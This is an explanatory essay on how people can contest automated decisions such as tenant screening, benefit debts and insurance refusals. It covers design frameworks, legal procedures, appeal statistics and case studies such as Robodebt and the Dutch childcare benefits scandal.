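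Arunkumar V tested 20 models on seven sets of rules, including those for food assistance and student aid. The study counted an explanation as valid if changing the facts it cited could reverse the refusal. When a refusal had several reasons, the leading commercial models gave valid explanations in 92% to 99% of cases, and the weakest model in 23%. Even among the leading models and others that reasoned before answering, most fell below 80% when a refusal had four or more independent reasons. Checking whether the stated reasons were correct did not catch the invalid explanations, but a strong model caught them when asked to judge whether acting on the explanation would work.

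The way a lender ranks its reasons can have a similar effect. Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons for a refusal with a version of SHAP, which splits any joint effect between the factors that produce it. Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk, though neither adds any alone. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The method assigns 2 points each to the short history and the heavy use, so a notice with room for two reasons names the missed payments and the inquiries.

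Suppose this applicant missed the threshold by 3.5 points and the bank had misreported how much credit she was using. Correcting that entry would remove the full 4 points and get her the loan, but the notice would give her no reason to check it. Correcting either factor in the notice would not be enough.

The bank could instead rank each factor by what correcting it alone would achieve. That would help this applicant but not the family with the home, because correcting one of their two problems achieves nothing. To help the family, the bank would also have to test combinations. Forty factors have more than a trillion combinations but only 780 pairs, so the bank could check every pair quickly and catch a case like theirs.

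## Designing systems and outputs that can be contested

Even with a complete and faithful explanation, the tenant can contest the result only if the landlord has arranged in advance to receive her objection, look at her evidence and change the result. Researchers in design, law and computer science have proposed ways to build such arrangements into AI systems, though the early proposals were mostly for people who could log in to the system.

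### From professionals' tools to decision subjects

Tad Hirsch and colleagues introduced contestability as a design aim in 2017, in work on software that assessed psychotherapists from recordings of their sessions. They wanted therapists to be able to challenge the ratings. Unlike the tenant, the therapists used the software and were also assessed by it, so they could see a rating and compare it with what they remembered of the session.

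Marco Almada argued in 2019 for "contestability by design", which would also let people object while developers are still choosing data and models. Other researchers focused on the people affected by decisions. In 2020 Claudio Sarra argued that a human reviewer is not enough unless the decision subject and the operator can exchange arguments about the case. But *From Stem to Stern* (2024) describes design researchers as still concentrating on developers and end users, which leaves out most of the people affected by decisions.

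### Five features and six practices

The best-known framework comes from Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2022), in *Contestable AI by Design*, who drew it from 19 earlier papers. It lists five features of a contestable system:

| Feature | What it involves | Whom it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in safeguards | Limits on what the system can do alone, such as a second program that checks results and sends disagreements to a person | Decision subjects, who may never know about it |
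| Interactive controls | Ways to correct or override a result, or add missing context | Mainly the operator's staff |
| Explanations | How the whole process led to the decision, and why the operator thinks it is a good one | Mainly decision subjects |
| Requests for human review | A channel to someone who can change the decision | Decision subjects and people acting for them |
| Tools for scrutiny | Documents and performance figures about the system as a whole | Decision subjects, people affected indirectly, and outside groups |

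The framework also has six practices, mostly for developers:

1. *Safeguards before development.* Developers anticipate harm and settle who may contest what. This serves everyone the system will affect.
2. *Agonistic development.* People affected directly or indirectly argue with developers about data and modelling choices, repeatedly and not in a single consultation.
3. *Quality assurance during development.* Developers test for bias and collect feedback from operators' staff and decision subjects while they can still make changes.
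4. *Quality assurance after deployment.* Operators monitor results and use corrections and appeals to improve the system, which mainly helps future decision subjects.
5. *Risk mitigation.* Staff and decision subjects learn what the system can and can't do.
6. *Third-party oversight.* Regulators and civil society groups inspect the system for people who can't do so themselves.

The most useful item for the tenant might be a built-in safeguard. A program that compared dates of birth before counting an eviction would have stopped the mistake without any effort from her, and it would equally help refused applicants who never complain. Her child is included only among the people "affected indirectly", who can take part in development or examine documents but have no channel of their own for contesting a decision.

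Alfrink and colleagues acknowledge that many of the papers behind the framework did not test their ideas in practice, and that the framework doesn't explain how to use it in a design project. They expect it to suit local government quite well. It may suit private landlords less well, since voters can't replace them.

### Algocate: arguing from stated norms

Other researchers have tried to make part of the argument computable. In 2021 Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer presented Algocate, a prototype they applied to credit decisions. It relies on a distinction between explaining a decision, which helps someone understand it, and justifying it, which aims to convince them that it is good. To justify a decision, an operator needs a *norm*, a standard of good decisions that is independent of the model. Without one, the operator could only argue that the decision was right because the model produced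 it.

The process works roughly like this:

1. The operator records its norms. These can be explicit rules, goals such as a low rate of default, or past decisions that it regards as correct.
2. The person states what the decision should have been and why.
3. The software looks for norms that apply to the case, and for evidence that they support either the decision or the objection.
4. If the norms favour the objection, the operator has to reconsider.

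Suppose the screening company has a rule that an eviction counts only if both the name and the date of birth match the applicant's. If the tenant objects that the dates differ, the eviction doesn't count under that rule, and the refusal is no longer justified. Without such a rule, the software might classify refusing her as justified only because landlords had refused 90% of past applicants with an eviction on file.

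Algocate therefore needs a fairly complete set of norms, but the operator usually writes them and could leave out the ones it often breaks. Many norms are also hard to write down. For example, no list covers every good reason to overlook an eviction.

The distinction between explanation and justification is useful even without the software. Muralidharan and Savulescu argue that an account of why a decision is correct helps people contest it more than access to the algorithm's inner workings does. Kolarova and Schmude similarly argue in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* (2025) that people need a system's rationale as well as a description of the system to contest its decisions.

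### Computational argumentation

Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024), in *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation*, propose a more general method. They say a contestable system needs explanations, a way to receive grounds for an objection, a way to interact with the objector, and a means of redress. Their example is a bank whose rules grant loans only to people in continuous employment and exclude anyone who has taken a career break. An applicant who took parental leave could object to the refusal alone, to the reasoning that counted her leave as a gap in employment, or to the rule itself. If she succeeds, the bank could add an exception for parental leave, which would also help later applicants.

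*Computational argumentation* represents such a dispute as a set of arguments, some of which attack others. In a common version, an argument stands if nothing attacks it or if every argument that attacks it has fallen. The tenant's dispute might look like this:

- A: Refuse her, because her score is 53.
- B: The score is wrong, because the eviction isn't hers. (Attacks A.)
- C: The eviction is hers, because the names match. (Attacks B.)
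- D: The names prove little, because the court file gives another date of birth. (Attacks C.)

Nothing attacks D, so D stands and C falls. B then stands, and A, the refusal, falls. But if the company adds that the court clerk may have mistyped the date, and nobody answers, the same calculation restores the refusal. The software can work out the consequences of an argument even if it can't judge whether the argument is good.

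In *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions*, Dignum, Michael and colleagues (2025) describe a dispute in which the operator and the person affected take turns making arguments, and whoever can't produce a strong enough reply loses. Unsupported claims are the weakest arguments, and the strongest are those that rest on perceived facts, such as a date of birth on an identity card.

The tenant has reason to worry about this ranking, because the perceived facts are the ones the system used as inputs, and a false eviction record would be among them. Dignum and colleagues allow people to dispute an incorrect input, but someone still has to decide whether the court file is better evidence than the company's database. They also note that automated arbitration would require the institution to set a strict list of admissible arguments and evidence. A tenant who was evicted after the building was sold could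 lose because the list did not include that explanation. Dignum and colleagues suggest that people should also be able to contest the list.

These methods could help a caseworker see which points remain unanswered, but they are further from replacing the caseworker. Leofante and colleagues accept that combining the pieces into a complete contestable system will take considerable engineering.

### Scoring the system itself

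*Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues, 2025) sets out to define contestability formally and measure it. Under its definition, every explanation must enable each affected party to take some action that is within their abilities. Each party must also be able to get a decision corrected or the system changed in at least one case. This second condition is weak, because a landlord could satisfy it by letting each tenant win one kind of dispute and lose all others.

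Their Contestability Assessment Score runs from 0 to 1. The operator fills in a questionnaire about eight properties, divides its marks for each by the maximum, multiplies by a weight and adds up the results. They illustrate it with a hospital system that helps radiologists read chest X-rays:

| Property | Weight | Hospital's marks | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | 0.30 | 1 of 2 | 0.150 |
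| Openness to contestation | 0.12 | 1 of 2 | 0.060 |
| Traceability | 0.12 | 6 of 10 | 0.072 |
| Built-in safeguards | 0.12 | 1 of 1 | 0.120 |
| Adapting to challenges | 0.10 | 1 of 2 | 0.050 |
| Audits | 0.10 | 1 of 2 | 0.050 |
| Ease of contestation | 0.07 | 2 of 10 | 0.014 |
| Quality of explanations | 0.07 | 25 of 50 | 0.035 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.551 |

The hospital gets more than half the available marks, although only clinicians, not patients, can start a challenge. Adding up the scores for each property lets a high score on one hide the absence of another. A system that nobody could contest would score zero for openness, ease and adapting to challenges, but it could still reach 0.71 if it were perfect in other respects.

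Moreira and colleagues also report that an improved version of the system would score 0.927, but their table gives it full credit for openness despite listing a mark of 1 out of 2. If the 1 is right, the total is 0.867. They acknowledge that the assessments are subjective. The questionnaire is still a reasonable checklist, and an operator could avoid the worst problem by setting a minimum score for each property and publishing a separate result for people who aren't users.

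### Fixed rules or open standards

Someone has to decide how a challenge proceeds, whatever the software can do. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) classify procedures for contesting AI decisions by two choices that lawmakers make. The first is between a fixed rule, which settles details such as notice and time limits in advance, and an open standard, which grants a right to contest and leaves the details to others. The second is whether to provide only a procedure or to combine it with substantive rights that give people grounds for winning.

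Existing laws fit the four resulting types roughly as follows:

| | Fixed rule | Open standard |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly procedure | US notice-and-takedown system for online copyright | Article 22 of the GDPR |
| Procedure and substantive rights | US Fair Credit Billing Act | The EU's "right to be forgotten" in search results |

The Fair Credit Billing Act shows how fixed rules can help someone without a lawyer. A cardholder has 60 days to report a billing error in writing. The card company must acknowledge the letter within 30 days and resolve the dispute within two billing cycles or 90 days, whichever comes first. Meanwhile, the cardholder can withhold the disputed amount. The Act also defines what counts as a billing error, so both sides know what can be disputed.

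An open standard allows the procedure to suit the decision. A suspended driver needs an answer within days, while a dispute about a model's treatment of older applicants might take months. But when lawmakers leave the details open, the operator usually sets them, and it benefits when few people complete the procedure. Fixed rules can also be abused. Under the copyright system, someone can get lawful material taken down by sending a false claim in the right form, at least until the person who posted it objects.

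The best arrangement for the tenant would combine the two. The law could fix the parts that operators can exploit, such as notice, deadlines and the reviewer's authority, and leave the grounds for contesting a decision open so that she could raise a problem nobody had foreseen.

### What an output should carry

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) lists five ways a challenge to a decision can fail. People may not know why the operator made the decision, or they may have an explanation but no evidence to test it against. They may have evidence but no forum to hear it, or a forum with no standards for deciding. They may also win without changing anything. A good notice can supply the reasons and evidence, but the other three failures depend on what the operator does after sending it.

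Stewart examined 168 legal disputes over algorithms and found that challengers with some access to evidence won 101 of the 109 that had ended, while those without access won 1 of 11. Stewart acknowledges that these figures are weak evidence of how much access would help other people, because only some disputes ever reach a court or regulator. Stewart also classified the cases alone, and in borderline ones counted plaintiffs as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim. Some of those plaintiffs may have won because their claim was strong to begin with.

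Someone who never sees the system needs the output, or the letter reporting it, to carry at least the following:

| Item | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Notice that software was used, and its result | She doesn't know there is anything to contest |
| Case reference | Staff can't find the decision, or they look at a newer one |
| Inputs and their sources | She can't spot a false entry or have it corrected where it came from |
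| Rule and threshold | She can't tell whether a correction would change the result |
| Model version | The company explains a different model from the one that scored her |
| Responsible body | Each company refers her to the other |
| Channel | Her objection goes to an address that nobody reads |
| Deadlines for both sides | The apartment goes to someone else while she waits |

The rule must cover both how the score is calculated and how the score leads to a consequence. Bayamlıoğlu calls the rules for this second step "decisional norms". In his example, an insurer turns a predicted health risk into a higher premium. The landlord's threshold of 60 is such a norm, and it isn't part of the screening company's formula.

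### The notice the tenant should have received

Here is a notice with all these items, using invented names and dates:

> **Your application for apartment 4B**
>
> 8 June 2026. Case reference: 4B-0317.
>
> We have refused your application because of a score from Northgate Screening. You scored 53, and we accept applicants who score 60 or more. None of our staff read your file before this decision.
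>
> Northgate calculated your score as follows:
>
> - Starting points: 40
> - Income of three times the rent, from your payslips: +30
> - One eviction, Milford court, case 21-0482, 2021: −25
> - Four years in your current job, from your application: +8
>
> Northgate bought the eviction record from Castle Data and matched it to you by name only. Without it, you would have scored 78.
>
> Northgate counts evictions because, in its 2019–2023 records, tenants with an eviction fell behind on rent about twice as often as tenants without one. It used version 3.2 of its formula and has kept a copy of your file.
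>
> If you think any of this is wrong or unfair, you have until 15 June to call, write or use our online form. You don't need an account, and someone else can contact us for you. You don't need proof to get a review, but we welcome anything that might help, including information about other people in your household.
>
> Our lettings manager, who took no part in this decision, will review it and can accept you whatever your score. She will reply with reasons by 18 June. We will hold the apartment until 15 June, or until she replies if you ask for a review.
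>
> We are responsible for this decision. Northgate is responsible for your file and score, and we will forward your objection to it. You can also complain to the housing regulator.

The tenant would probably find the mistake within a minute. "Matched by name only" is the most useful phrase in the notice and the one a company would least want to include, because it shows how weak the match was. The sentence about unpaid rent would help a tenant who really had been evicted, because she could test its claim by asking whether Northgate had separated evictions for unpaid rent from those that followed the sale of a building.

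The notice is short partly because the formula has only four terms. For a model with 400 inputs, the notice would need to summarize the ones that mattered and offer the full list on request. If people may ask the model "what if" questions, or the company has measured how much equally good models disagree, the notice should mention that too.

A chatbot's operator can't send such a notice to a stranger, because it doesn't know that its answer has harmed her or where to find her. Instead, each answer about a named person could include a reference, the date, the model version, any sources and a link to a complaint form that doesn't require an account. If an employer asked about an applicant and showed her the answer, she could quote the reference, and the operator could look up what its chatbot had written. This wouldn't help an applicant whom the employer rejected without showing her the answer.

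### What has to stand behind the notice

**Records.** The screening company must be able to reconstruct the score of 53. Alfrink and colleagues recommend recording the state of the model, the inputs and the decision rules at the time of each output, and suggest that even a simple internal log could be a huge improvement. Aler Tubella (2020) proposes combining established software engineering with explicit rules to give people the assurances they need when they contest an opaque system. The company should also record who received each score so that it knows where to send corrections.

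The lettings manager who reviews the software's decision needs the authority to accept the tenant, and time to look at evidence the software didn't have, such as the court file. Contestability summarises a comment on Colorado's rules in which Kerry Thornhill asks operators to record, at the time, what the human decision-maker actually considered. Those records would let a regulator tell whether the person reviewed the decision or just signed it off. Human reviewers also make mistakes and have prejudices, so Alfrink and colleagues recommend comparing the reviewers' results with those of the automated procedure.

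Thornhill also asks for protection against avoidable harm while a review is pending. An agency can keep paying a benefit during the review, but holding an apartment is harder because other people want it. If the rent is $1,500 a month, an extra ten days costs the landlord about $500. If twenty refused applicants could each hold the apartment for ten days in turn, it would stand empty for more than six months. A single period for all challenges, as in the notice, avoids this. A landlord with many similar apartments could instead promise a successful challenger the next one.

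**Corrections.** Once the company accepts that the eviction isn't hers, the correction has to reach Castle Data and everyone who received the 53. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* points out that an individual challenge can uncover a systemic error. Here the company could search for every other file in which it matched an eviction by name alone, which might help hundreds of people who never knew they had a reason to complain.

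### Privacy, security, gaming and cost

The notice creates a privacy problem because the eviction it lists is another woman's. Including that woman's old address would help the tenant show that the record is not her own, but would reveal more about a stranger. The court, year and case number are probably enough to start a review. Keeping every file and score for years also leaves more data that could be stolen, so the company should delete them once the time for complaints and lawsuits has passed.

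An open channel also needs some check on identity, or a former partner could use it to find out the tenant's income. But strict checks can keep out the people the channel is for, as Carmen Arroyo's attempts to get her son's report show. One answer is to require less proof of identity from someone who submits evidence than from someone who asks to see the file, because a stranger who sends in a court document learns nothing by doing so.

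Secrecy is easier to justify in fraud detection than in tenant scoring, because organised fraudsters could avoid the patterns that trigger an investigation if a benefits agency published them all. The agency can still tell a claimant which facts about her it relied on, and let a regulator or other trusted intermediary inspect the rule. Cryptographers have also developed *zero-knowledge proofs*, which a company could use to prove that it had applied the same secret formula to everyone, but such a proof would not have helped the tenant, whose problem was the false record.

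Chatbots have made it easy to write long, plausible objections, so operators may receive many more weak ones. A form with fields for what is wrong and what the reviewer should check would help more than a demand for proof, which would also exclude honest people who can't get any.

Reviews also cost little when the company spreads the expense over everyone it scores. Suppose a screening company scores 100,000 applicants a year, landlords refuse 30,000 of them, and 4% of those refused contest their scores. At 45 minutes each, the 1,200 reviews would take 900 hours. At $40 an hour, they would cost $36,000, or 36 cents per applicant scored. If half of the refused applicants contested, the cost would rise to $4.50 per applicant scored.

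### When the system should not exist

A complaints channel can also do harm by making a bad system look acceptable. Legitimacy is often an explicit aim of research on contestability. Elkin-Koren and Perel (2023) propose contestation by design partly to legitimise the way AI systems shape norms of online speech, and *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023) cites Henin and Le Métayer's view that a system without contestability lacks legitimacy. An operator could take this to mean that adding an appeals form is enough to make a system legitimate.

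Even with clear notices and fast reviews, the agency running Australia's Robodebt system could have cancelled the debts of people who complained and kept calculating everyone else's from averaged income. It could also have cited the successful appeals as proof that its safeguards worked.

A system that corrects only the decisions people contest could miss most of its errors. In a hypothetical example, an agency sends 10,000 debt notices, 500 people contest them and 300 win. The agency then checks 200 of the uncontested notices at random and finds that 90 are wrong. That suggests about 4,275 errors among the 9,500 uncontested notices, so the system has corrected less than 7% of all errors.

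Alfrink and colleagues recognise that operators might use procedures to cover for negligence, and respond that operators should have to account for the choices that led to a dispute. This is sensible, but the requirement needs consequences attached. An operator could commit to checking a random sample of uncontested decisions and to suspending the system if the error rate exceeds a published limit. People should also be able to object to the system as a whole, and their objections should reach someone with the power to end its use, which a lettings manager or caseworker doesn't have.

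An article from the University of Melbourne raises the question of whether people should be able to contest the decision to use an algorithm at all. The people it affects are usually better off contesting that decision before an operator buys the algorithm. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* includes the rejection of AI among the practices that researchers should study. A tenants' union that persuades a city to ban scoring by eviction record does more for people with evictions than individual reviews do. But the ban wouldn't help a tenant whose landlord keeps using the old score, so she would still need the notice.

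## What happens when people contest decisions

Most people who are refused something never appeal, but many of those who do appeal win.

### Whether a right to appeal makes decisions seem fairer

Researchers have mostly studied what people think of appeals, which is easier to measure than whether appeals improve decisions. *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) tested several forms of appeal against automated content moderation in a large online experiment. Compared with having no appeal, none of them made the decisions seem fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or made people feel more in control.

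Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, found a more encouraging result. They asked 267 people to read about Kim, a fictional customer whose bank had refused a loan for a home or a holiday. Versions of the story differed in whether Kim received an explanation, whether a human oversaw the software and whether Kim could contest the refusal. Explanations made the information Kim received seem fairer, and a right to contest made the procedure seem fairer. Human oversight made no measurable difference.

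Participants did not think Kim had much of a say, even when Kim could appeal. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated Kim's voice in the process at −1.84 without an appeal, and at −0.81 or −0.65 with one, depending on the type of appeal.

The two experiments may have produced different results because participants already had opinions about Facebook but none about Kim's bank. Participants in the loan study also had no money at stake, so their answers don't show how people feel after a real appeal. A procedure that seems fair may still not correct any wrong decisions.

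Human involvement may matter more when the human does more. In the loan study, a person checked only cases where the software was unsure. In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025), 223 people read about a city looking for illegal holiday rentals. They thought a human working with software was more capable and benevolent than software alone. People who thought the decision-maker was capable and honest also tended to think the process was fair.

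In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who rent out their homes. They showed them a fictional letter that accused them of renting illegally and warned of a fine of up to €21,750. A sheet with the letter listed what had raised their risk score, such as "Street code +3.87". All 21 most wanted to know why the system had flagged them, and the list of weights did not explain this. One participant said, "Tell me the things I have actually missed."

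People who imagined that they had never rented out the home also saw that this would be hard to prove. Several participants thought it unfair to have to correct the software's mistakes at all, and a few wanted compensation for their time.

### How many people appeal, and how many win

Some of the best figures on real appeals come from Medicare Advantage, the private plans that provide public health insurance to more than half of Americans on Medicare. These plans require *prior authorization*, meaning the insurer must approve certain treatments in advance. Insurers increasingly use AI and other software to handle the requests, but the published figures don't separate refusals that involved software from those that people made unaided.

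Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million prior authorization requests in 2024, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), from the US health policy research organisation KFF. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, up from 7.5% in 2019, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part.

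The rates vary widely by type of care. The table also includes figures for care after a hospital stay, from KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026), which draws on two reports by the US health department's inspector general.

| Type of care | Requests refused | Refusals appealed | Appeals won |
|---|---|---|---|
| All care, 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% |
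| Skilled nursing facilities | 12% | 18% | 95% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% |
| Long-term care hospitals | 65% | 36% | 36% |

Patients who won still had to wait, because an initial refusal delayed this kind of care by five to six days on average, often while they stayed in the hospital and paid a daily charge.

The newest figures, for 2025, are in KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). The largest insurers reversed 67% of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid plans and 43% in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. The fall in Medicare Advantage from 81% to 67% may not be real, because the 2025 figure covers only non-urgent requests to large insurers and weights each insurer by its number of members instead of its number of appeals.

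In the EU, people can challenge platforms' moderation decisions under the Digital Services Act. The European Commission reported in early 2026 that users had challenged about 165 million decisions through platforms' own complaint systems since 2024, and that platforms had reversed about 30% of them. Far fewer people go on to an outside body. In the first half of 2025, these bodies reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about content on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

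Reversals can also happen by default. Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, ruled against platforms in about three quarters of its first 1,500 or so decisions. Many of those rulings were made by default because the platform had not sent it the disputed content, so they show little about whether the platform's original decision was right.

### Why the reversal rate is not the error rate

It is tempting to conclude from the Medicare Advantage figures that four in five refusals are wrong. A lawsuit filed against the insurer UnitedHealth in 2023 makes roughly this inference. It alleges that nH Predict, software that estimates how long a patient will need care, has an error rate of 90%, because patients win more than 90% of appeals. By the plaintiffs' own estimate, only about 0.2% of patients appeal. (UnitedHealth denies that the software makes coverage decisions.)

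People who appeal are not a random sample of those refused. A doctor is more likely to appeal when the patient's records clearly support the treatment than when the request is doubtful. In 2024, about 472,000 refusals in Medicare Advantage were appealed, and insurers reversed about 381,000 of them. These figures alone can't show what share of all refusals were wrong. It would be about 9% if the 3.6 million refusals that nobody appealed were all correct, and 81% if they were wrong as often as the appealed ones.

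*Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*, a 2022 report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), examined a random sample of 250 refusals from one week in June 2019, whether or not anyone had appealed them. An estimated 13% of refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules, so the insurers should probably have approved them.

Combining this with the appeal figures for 2019 gives a rough error rate for the refusals that nobody appealed. People appealed 7.5% of refusals that year and won about 80% of the time, so reversals made up about 6% of all refusals. If every reversal corrected one of these mistakes, the remaining mistakes were 7% of all refusals, or about 8% of those that nobody appealed. If the reversals happened only because doctors sent in missing documents, the error rate for refusals that nobody appealed could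 be as high as 14%.

These rates are far below 80%, but at 8%, the unappealed refusals of 2024 would still include about 290,000 mistakes. Appeals in 2019 would have corrected at most about half of all mistakes. These are rough estimates because the sample was small and the rules have changed since.

A reversal doesn't always prove that the refusal was wrong. If a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there lowers the plan's public quality rating. KFF points out that an insurer that expects few appeals may therefore prefer to approve them. Such an insurer could refuse too many requests, approve nearly all of those that people appeal, and still save money on the refusals that nobody appeals.

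### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt system, which estimated welfare recipients' fortnightly earnings by averaging their annual income, let people contest its results from the start. When the average didn't match what someone had reported, the agency asked them to explain the difference online. They often had to find payslips or bank statements from several years earlier. If they didn't reply or couldn't find the documents, the agency usually treated the average as their real income and demanded repayment.

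The agency had no evidence of what a person had earned in a particular fortnight, but the person had to disprove its estimate, which reversed the burden of proof. Someone who had moved house and never received the agency's letter could end up with a debt without knowing there was anything to contest.

Some people contested their debts and won. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that the agency had to prove the debt and that averaging could not do so. He made several more rulings like this. An appeal by the government might have produced a binding judgment, but it didn't appeal, and the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level. The agency therefore lost individual cases and kept using the same method for everyone else.

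Legal aid lawyers then looked for a case that could settle the question in court. Madeleine Masterton, a nurse, sued in February 2019, but the agency dropped her debt before a judge could rule. The lawyers brought a second case, for Deanna Amato. In November 2019 the government stopped relying on averaging alone. Days later, more than two and a half years after Carney's first ruling, it conceded in court that Amato's debt had no valid basis.

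In May 2020 the government promised to refund about A$721 million to some 373,000 people. A class action led to further compensation. In 2023 a royal commission called the scheme "crude and cruel". In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, parents told to repay childcare benefits could object to the tax authority and then go to court, but for years most of them lost at both stages. The authority paid the benefits in advance and could later demand proof of what parents had spent. If a parent had failed to pay a small part of the costs herself, or could not document it, the authority often reclaimed the whole year's benefit. Some families had to repay tens of thousands of euros.

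From 2013 the authority used a self-learning model to help choose which applications to check. Not having Dutch nationality could raise an applicant's risk score. An official examined the high-scoring applications but was given no explanation of why the model had selected them. The parents didn't know about the score, so they could contest only the demand for documents that followed.

In 2014 the authority stopped the benefits of about 300 families who used one childcare agency in Eindhoven. It suspected the agency of fraud and made the parents prove they were entitled to the money. Some parents sent in the same documents repeatedly without learning what was missing, and the authority withheld relevant papers from the courts. The national ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of these families in 2017, but the government did not agree to compensate them until late 2019.

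The Dutch Council of State made the problem worse by holding for years that the law required parents who hadn't paid their full share of the costs to repay the whole benefit. A parent could get a hearing, prove nearly all her costs and still lose everything. The Council abandoned this interpretation in October 2019 and later acknowledged that it should have done so sooner.

It took a persistent lawyer, journalists and members of parliament to expose the scandal. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020 that parents had suffered "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned in January 2021. The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, many of whom waited years for compensation.

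Better notices and faster reviews would have helped many Australians, who could at least win their individual cases. Dutch parents mostly couldn't, because the courts accepted the rule that was ruining them, so they also needed the rule overturned.

### Whether human reviewers catch the software's mistakes

Many laws on automated decisions rely on a human to correct the software. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect. Reviewers often follow wrong recommendations and override correct ones. He warns that requiring human oversight can therefore make a flawed system look safe and shift the blame to the person who approves its decisions. He proposes requiring agencies to show that the planned oversight works before they use an algorithm.

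Explanations don't reliably help people recognise which AI recommendations are correct. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl found that showing people which features an AI had relied on didn't help them do this. It did affect how fair people thought the recommendations were, which was related to how often they followed them.

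Experiments published in 2025 also raise the concern that people will follow biased AI advice. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy to make hiring or lending decisions with an AI's advice. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as a fair one. At the University of Washington, Wilson and colleagues had 528 people choose job applicants with simulated AI recommendations. Without recommendations, participants chose white and non-white applicants about equally often. When the recommendations were severely biased, participants followed them about 90% of the time.

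The participants in these experiments were making first decisions, and nobody had complained. A reviewer hearing an appeal has an advantage because the person contesting the decision can point to a specific mistake and send new evidence. The workers at the child-welfare hotline, who often disregarded wrong risk scores, also had information the software lacked. A lettings manager who receives a court file with another woman's date of birth can spot the mistake without being good at judging algorithms.

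The inspector general's 2026 findings on nursing care suggest that reviewers do change decisions when someone appeals. The American Hospital Association reports that naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, handled half of all requests for nursing facilities and refused 14% of them, compared with 11% for requests that insurers handled themselves. Insurers reversed 97% of naviHealth's refusals on appeal. They deferred far less than people did in the experiments, although they also had a reason to avoid independent review.

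Human reviewers also make mistakes. The 2022 report also examined cases in which insurers had refused to pay for treatment that patients had already received. It found that 18% of the refused claims met the relevant rules, and that most of the mistakes came from people overlooking documents or from badly programmed systems. Adding a reviewer helps only if that person looks at the evidence more carefully than the first reviewer did.

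### Who appeals

Property tax appeals provide better evidence of how groups differ than the Medicare Advantage figures, which don't show the income or language of the people who appeal. US counties commonly use statistical models to estimate what homes are worth, and owners can appeal if the estimate seems too high. *The Assessment Gap* (Avenancio-León and Howard, 2022) reported that minority homeowners in the Chicago area were less likely to appeal than others, were less likely to win if they did, and got smaller reductions if they won.

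Property tax appeals can widen inequality even if every successful appeal is justified. When some owners get their assessments reduced, the county may raise the same revenue by charging everyone else slightly more, including people whose assessments were also too high but who never appealed.

In *Understanding Contestability on the Margins*, Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues (2024) studied why people struggle to contest decisions about land ownership near Chennai in India and affordable housing around Boston. The agencies making these decisions didn't use algorithms, but several places are developing them for similar decisions. The researchers interviewed applicants, officials, lawyers and charity workers, and concluded that clear information was necessary but not enough. People could usually contest a decision only because someone helped them through the process.

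The researchers call this help "accompaniment", a term from community health care that means staying with a task until the person being helped considers it finished. Giving the tenant a form isn't enough, because the tenant may still need a charity worker or someone else to call the landlord when he doesn't respond. Karusala and colleagues also want agencies to do more to prevent wrongful refusals, so that fewer people need this help.

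People who rent out their homes, a fairly well-off group, also wanted support. Many of those Yurrita and colleagues interviewed asked for an independent third party with legal and technical knowledge, especially for people who don't know how the local administration works. In the workshops described in *Contestability For Content Moderation* (Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, 2021), people affected by moderation decisions also asked for representation, better communication and more compassion.

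### Automatic reviews, advocates, groups and AI

Medicaid and marketplace plans have no automatic independent review like Medicare Advantage's. The inspector general has suggested that such review makes insurers check appeals more carefully, which may help explain why Medicare Advantage insurers reverse more of their refusals. But the plans cover different people and treatments, so KFF's comparison can't show that automatic review caused the difference. Even with automatic review, patients have to file the first appeal, and nearly nine in ten don't.

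Randomised trials show that lawyers make a large difference in some settings. In a Massachusetts court, Greiner and colleagues randomly offered tenants facing eviction either full representation or more limited help. About two thirds of those offered full representation kept their homes, compared with about one third of the others. But in Greiner and Pattanayak's study of unemployment benefit appeals, offering representation by law students had no clear effect on who won, and it delayed the decisions. One likely reason for the lack of a clear effect is that the judges asked questions and gathered evidence themselves. An active reviewer may therefore do part of an advocate's job, at least in simple cases.

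Robodebt's victims recovered far more through a class action than most could have won alone. Some people interviewed about holiday rentals said they would contest their own case individually but would challenge the system only with others. One said that if more people got the letter, "then maybe a consortium could be formed". People who want to act together first have to find each other, which is difficult when each person receives a private letter and isn't told how many others were sent.

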